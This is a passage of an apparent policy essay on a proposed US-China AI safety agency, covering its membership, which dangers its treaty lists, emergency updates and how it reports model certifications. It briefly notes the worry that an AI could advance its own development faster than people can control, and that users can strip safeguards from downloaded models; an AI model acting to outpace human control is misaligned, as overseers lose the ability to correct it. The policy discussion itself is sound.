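The agency could begin with only the United States and China. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries have kept up talks on shared risks when the meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides found them useful. Their model is a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. The precedent is mixed, because China cancelled those meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, but they resumed in 2024. Other countries could join the AI agency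 later if they accepted Article 1 unchanged. A country whose hospitals and power companies rely on American or Chinese models would have good reason to want the agency's warnings, and it could still go to the UN or the World AI Cooperation Organization for training and equipment.

Even people who want a narrow agenda disagree about what belongs on it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments discuss cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, and leave out export controls and open-source policy. Article 1 omits reliability failures because most are not catastrophic. An agency that tests models could not leave out open weights, however, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they download.

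The dangers that Article 1 lists have changed much less than the technology. This matters because a stronger objection is that AI changes too fast for a list that needs both governments' consent. Governments were already worried about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Article 1 still consists of those dangers. The tests and thresholds become outdated much sooner, but under Article 5 the technical staff could update them without a new treaty.

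The list could still miss a danger. TC260 now warns that AI may advance its own development faster than people can control, and a model could do that without escaping or helping anyone build a weapon. The EU chapter's drafters wanted a way to make emergency updates in "very rare and exceptional cases". A similar clause could let the two presidents add a danger to the list for six months. The addition would then lapse unless both governments agreed in writing to keep it. If either president refused to add the danger, the agency would have to wait to address it.

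Critics could also take the agency's silence on censorship as approval. The founders could state in the treaty that neither government endorses the other's rules on speech and that both remain free to criticise them. This would have few drawbacks, but it would not reassure everyone, particularly if Chinese companies began to advertise their models as internationally approved.

How the agency reports its results would matter more than a disclaimer. If it certified a Chinese chatbot as "safe" (anquan), the developer could use the certificate to reassure customers about a product that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings. The agency should instead publish a narrow finding, such as that the model stayed below the limit for help with biological weapons, and forbid companies to describe this as general approval. The US government could still run its own tests for censorship, as it did with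 DeepSeek, and publish the results separately.
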